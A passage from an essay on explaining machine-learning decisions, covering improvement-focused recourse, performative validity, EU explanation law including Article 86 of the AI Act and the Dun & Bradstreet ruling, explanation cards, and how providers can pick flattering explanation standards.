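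| Smoothed gradients | Useful for moderate changes, but they can hide reliance on single pixels | Unreliable: they can be zero where a change would work | Poor: they are slopes of the model | Weak: they credit suppressors | Weak: an average slope does not show what decided the case |
| Pattern methods | Partial: they show what the output varies with, not every feature used | Poor: a feature with a value of zero can still change the output | Poor alone: association is not causation | Good for single features, but they miss some features that matter only together | Partial: they may omit a feature the model used |
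| Counterfactuals | Good for one precise question, such as whether sex changed a decision | Good while the model and the other features stay the same | Poor unless they change only causes | Weak: the change may involve a suppressor | Partial: they help a person contest a decision but do not defend the rule |
| Readable models | Best: the whole rule is open to inspection | Good: applicants can work out every route to approval | Poor alone: a coefficient is not an effect | Weak alone: a large weight may belong to a suppressor | Good: everyone can see the rule, though someone must still defend it |

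The entries for the two kinds of Shapley value match Chen and colleagues' loan and gene experiments, in which each kind did better at a different task. The choice of method for a single purpose is often clear, except when the purpose is to change the real outcome, because no method listed for that purpose works without causal knowledge.

People use explanations of models to decide how to change an outcome. Haufe and colleagues describe intensive-care research that uses explanations of a model predicting death to look for treatments. But a feature can help predict an outcome without causing it. If a genetic condition affects behaviour, a model can use the behaviour to detect the condition, but changing the behaviour would not cure it. Subhash and colleagues compare a heart patient who wants to lower a future risk with a loan applicant who wants approval, and require in both cases that acting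 on the listed features changes the model's output. This is enough for the applicant's immediate aim, but the patient needs the actual risk to fall, which a change in the model's output does not guarantee.

### Getting accepted and becoming qualified

The same distinction matters for loans. If the made-up lender's first applicant stays at the same address for another twelve and a half years, the lender will approve the loan, but the applicant may be no more likely to repay it. *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)* (König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup, 2022) uses "acceptance" for a changed decision and "improvement" for a changed real outcome. In its example, a hospital admits untested visitors only if a model predicts that they do not have Covid-19. A visitor who hides a cough with cough drops gains acceptance without improvement, while one who gets vaccinated can gain both.

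They compare three kinds of advice, each of which looks for the cheapest option that meets a condition:

- Counterfactual explanation: the model accepts the altered input.
- Causal recourse: P( accepted | x, do(a) ) ≥ t
- Improvement-focused recourse: P( qualified | x, do(a) ) ≥ t

Here x is the person's current features, do(a) means taking action a in the real world, and t is the required probability. Causal recourse accounts for an action's side effects, such as having to move house for a new job, but like a counterfactual, it is designed only to change the model's decision.

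König and colleagues argue that advice should aim at improvement because this serves both lenders and applicants. A lender that promises to honour its advice commits itself to wrong decisions if the advice does not improve applicants. Without such a promise, applicants may spend years on changes that a new model does not take into account.

They tested the advice on simulated people, so they knew who would really become qualified. In one simulation, an employer predicted whether programmers had senior-level skill. Experience and education determined skill, while activity on GitHub, a site where programmers publish code, was only a sign of it. In another, every feature was a cause of the outcome. These are the results for advice tailored to the individual, with a required probability of 95% where the method uses one:

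| Simulation | Advice | Became qualified | Accepted by the original model | Accepted by similar models | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programmers | Counterfactual | 0% | 100% | 76% | 1.3 |
| Programmers | Causal recourse | 0% | 100% | 66% | 0.1 |
| Programmers | Improvement-focused | 98% | 98% | 98% | 11.2 |
| All features are causes | Counterfactual | 41% | 100% | 60% | 3.1 |
| All features are causes | Causal recourse | 49% | 100% | 67% | 2.4 |
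| All features are causes | Improvement-focused | 95% | 100% | 99% | 4.1 |

The similar models were refitted to the same data and were about as accurate as the original. They often rejected programmers who had only polished their GitHub profiles. Improvement-focused advice still worked when the model changed, because any accurate model will classify a qualified person as qualified.

When every feature was a cause, counterfactuals and causal recourse could not recommend changes that improved only the prediction, yet fewer than half of the people who followed the recommendations became qualified. The model accepted anyone whose predicted chance of being qualified was above 50%, so the easiest successful action took people just over that threshold.

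Advice that aims at improvement can also carry a guarantee of acceptance. Suppose people who follow it have an average chance γ of becoming qualified, and the model's scores remain accurate, so that their average score is also γ. The model accepts scores above a threshold c. Accepted people score at most 1 and rejected people at most c, so if a proportion η is accepted:

γ ≤ η + (1 − η) · c, and therefore η ≥ (γ − c) / (1 − c)

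With γ = 0.95 and c = 0.5, the model must accept at least 90% of them.

The main argument against recommending only real improvement is that it usually takes more effort, as the cost column shows. The exact gap means little, because König and colleagues chose the values themselves and weighted a step in education 50,000 times as heavily as a GitHub commit. They also accept that tricking a model may be justified if the model's task is morally questionable. Their method requires a causal diagram, and the individual version also requires the equations behind it, which lenders rarely have.

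### Advice that many people follow

The new models discussed so far were trained on old data. But if thousands of applicants follow the same advice, their behaviour becomes part of the data for the next model. *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (König, Fokkema and colleagues, 2025) studies this effect. Suppose an employer advises programmers to be more active on GitHub, and many install a tool that publishes trivial changes every day. Activity then no longer indicates skill, so the retrained model gives it little weight, and the people who followed the advice may be rejected again.

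Advice is performatively valid if the best retrained model still accepts everyone whom the original model would have accepted. One experiment used real college data to simulate admissions based on predicted first-year grades. After the model was retrained on a mixture of old data and data from people who had followed the advice, acceptance fell by nearly 80% for counterfactuals and causal recourse. It did not change for improvement-focused advice, here or in five artificial settings. The researchers had made it easier to change an effect of the outcome than a cause, so the experiment shows what happens when people can game a model but doesn't measure how often they can.

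Advice about causes is not always safe. In an example by König and colleagues, half of all applicants have a degree. Applicants also differ in autonomy, which is unrecorded and spread evenly between 0 and 1. Those with a degree are qualified if their autonomy is above 0.45, and those without one if it is above 0.55. Everyone with a degree is active on GitHub, but among applicants without one, only the qualified are.

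The original model accepts all degree holders, because 55% of them are qualified, and rejects applicants who have neither a degree nor GitHub activity. The rejected applicants all have autonomy below 0.55. If they get degrees, only the 18% with autonomy between 0.45 and 0.55 become qualified. The model cannot distinguish the new degree holders from the original ones. If the new degree holders make up 20% of the new data, the share of qualified people among all degree holders falls to 43%, and the retrained model rejects everyone with a degree, including the original holders.

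Requiring that most people who follow the advice become qualified as a result would have prevented this, if the adviser had calculated the 18% for the rejected group. But the simpler version of improvement-focused recourse, which needs only a causal diagram, would in this case use the average effect of a degree on the whole population. It would estimate a 55% chance of success and might recommend the degree.

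König and colleagues prove that advice confined to causes stays valid under some conditions. One is that the unrecorded influences are drawn afresh before the second decision, as the weather would be. Another is that the features carry the same information about those influences before and after the action, which holds for many simple linear models. They recommend that organisations give only advice that can improve a person's qualifications.

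### What European law asks for

European law gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions, but does not promise them advice that works. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) summarises Article 86 of the EU AI Act, which covers decisions that an organisation bases on the output of certain high-risk systems, such as credit scoring. An affected person can demand "clear and meaningful" explanations of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision if it has legal or similarly significant effects that they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The article applies only where other EU law does not already give the same right.

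"Clear" means that the explanation must be intelligible. The article does not mention faithfulness, but an account of the system's role is useful only if it is true, so it is reasonable to read the article as requiring both. It sets no test for either. The article also covers the whole decision, which may include a human's judgement. If a loan officer overruled the model, even a perfect set of Shapley values for the model's output would omit the main element of the decision.

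The EU's general data protection law covers decisions made entirely by automated means. *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided by the EU Court of Justice in 2025, concerned a customer whom a mobile phone company refused a contract after an automated credit check. The Court ruled that the company responsible must explain the procedure and principles "actually applied" to the person's data, in a concise and intelligible form. The judgment therefore requires both standards more plainly than Article 86 does. The words "actually applied" exclude a plausible account of some other procedure. The Court also held that handing over a complex formula is not enough, so even a completely faithful explanation can fail if the person cannot understand it.

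The Court suggested that it could be enough to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result. A counterfactual can do this and can be accurate and easy to read. But neither the judgment nor Article 86 requires that the suggested change improve the person's real prospects, or that it still lead to the promised result under a later model.

Article 13 of the AI Act separately requires companies that supply high-risk systems to make sure that the organisations using them can interpret the output and use it appropriately. This duty applies from December 2027 to stand-alone systems, and from August 2028 to those built into regulated products.

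### Explanation cards

A true and readable counterfactual can still mislead someone who tries to act on it. Günther and colleagues imagine a 32-year-old loan applicant who earns $50,000, has $4,000 in the bank, and learns that $14,000 would have secured the loan. She plans to save $5,000 a year and reach the target at 34. She is assuming that saving more than $14,000 would not hurt her application and that the advice will still hold when she is two years older, but either assumption can be false if the model is complicated.

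Their proposal is an explanation card, which adds a statement of where the explanation holds. They built one for a decision tree trained on German credit records. It advises a rejected applicant to open a savings account and save 100 Deutschmarks, and then lists the conditions:

- The advice holds for any larger amount of savings, provided that the applicant does not open a checking account.
- Housing and other loans make no difference.
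- A change in other features, such as the applicant's job or number of dependants, may lead to another refusal.
- The same advice applies to similar applicants under 26.5 years old who have no checking account and savings below 100 marks.

The card describes two regions. The first surrounds the suggested input, and the model accepts everyone in it. The second surrounds the applicant, and the model rejects everyone in it now but would accept them after the same change. Günther and colleagues prove that a counterfactual with neither region is uninformative about an arbitrarily complex model, in the sense of their earlier work, and that adding either region makes it informative. Even a region too small to help anyone would satisfy the theorem, so the card also has to give the region's size.

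For the made-up lender's first applicant, a card could state that an income of £45,000 or more is enough, whatever the debt, as long as the applicant has lived at the current address for at least a year. Someone about to move house for a better-paid job would then know that the advice would not apply after the move.

Cards for SHAP need more work. In one example, a doctor sees that age has a SHAP value of −0.22 for a patient aged 43 and about zero for patients aged 53, and might conclude that the model predicts a higher risk for older people. But the values for other features, such as chest pain during exercise, can also change with age, and in one of the examples the predicted risk fell as age rose. The card therefore plots the largest and smallest effects on the model's prediction when age is changed for about 50 similar patients. If the gap is wide, the doctor should not use the SHAP values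 to judge the effect of age.

Günther and colleagues have not yet tested whether cards reduce misunderstanding. Their loan card also describes only the current model. An applicant who moves 100 marks into a new account may be no more likely to repay, and if many applicants do this, the next model may ignore savings of that size. A lender could add an expiry date, since König and colleagues hold that advice should either stay valid indefinitely or have a clear end date. The card does help the applicant in a way its designers do not mention, by showing that opening a checking account would lose them the loan. This is odd enough that the applicant might want to challenge it.

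### Choosing the flattering standard

If the right standard depends on the purpose, a provider can choose the explanation it likes from several and then name a purpose that suits that explanation. A lender accused of using sex as a proxy could publish interventional Shapley values, which are zero for a feature the model does not use, and describe them as a check of the model's inputs. Providers can also adjust POE's weights until the explanation looks good. Mishra and colleagues warn of a cruder trick, in which a company under audit presents a different model that is just as accurate but whose explanations hide the original's bias.

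Requiring one standard for every purpose would not stop providers from picking the most convenient test. Faithfulness alone has several tests, which can rank the same explanations in opposite orders. A single standard would also leave some people with an accurate explanation that doesn't answer their question.

A better safeguard is for the person who needs the explanation, or a regulator acting for them, to choose the question instead of the provider. They should do this before anyone computes an answer, and the question then limits which methods are acceptable. If the question is whether decisions depend on sex, directly or indirectly, an explanation that assigns zero to the sex entry does not answer it. Sarpong and Commey's checklist would make the remaining choices visible, but auditors cannot tell from a list of assumptions whether the provider explained a substitute model. To check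 that, they need access to the model that made the decisions.

People can also have more than one purpose, and a provider may serve only the harmless one. König and colleagues describe a model that keeps someone out of an event because it associates their country of origin with Covid-19. Advice to get vaccinated would be sound and might well get the person in next time, but it would conceal the reason for the refusal. König and colleagues recommend also giving the person a counterfactual showing how a different country of origin would have lowered the predicted risk. The person can't change their country of origin, but they need this explanation to contest the decision.
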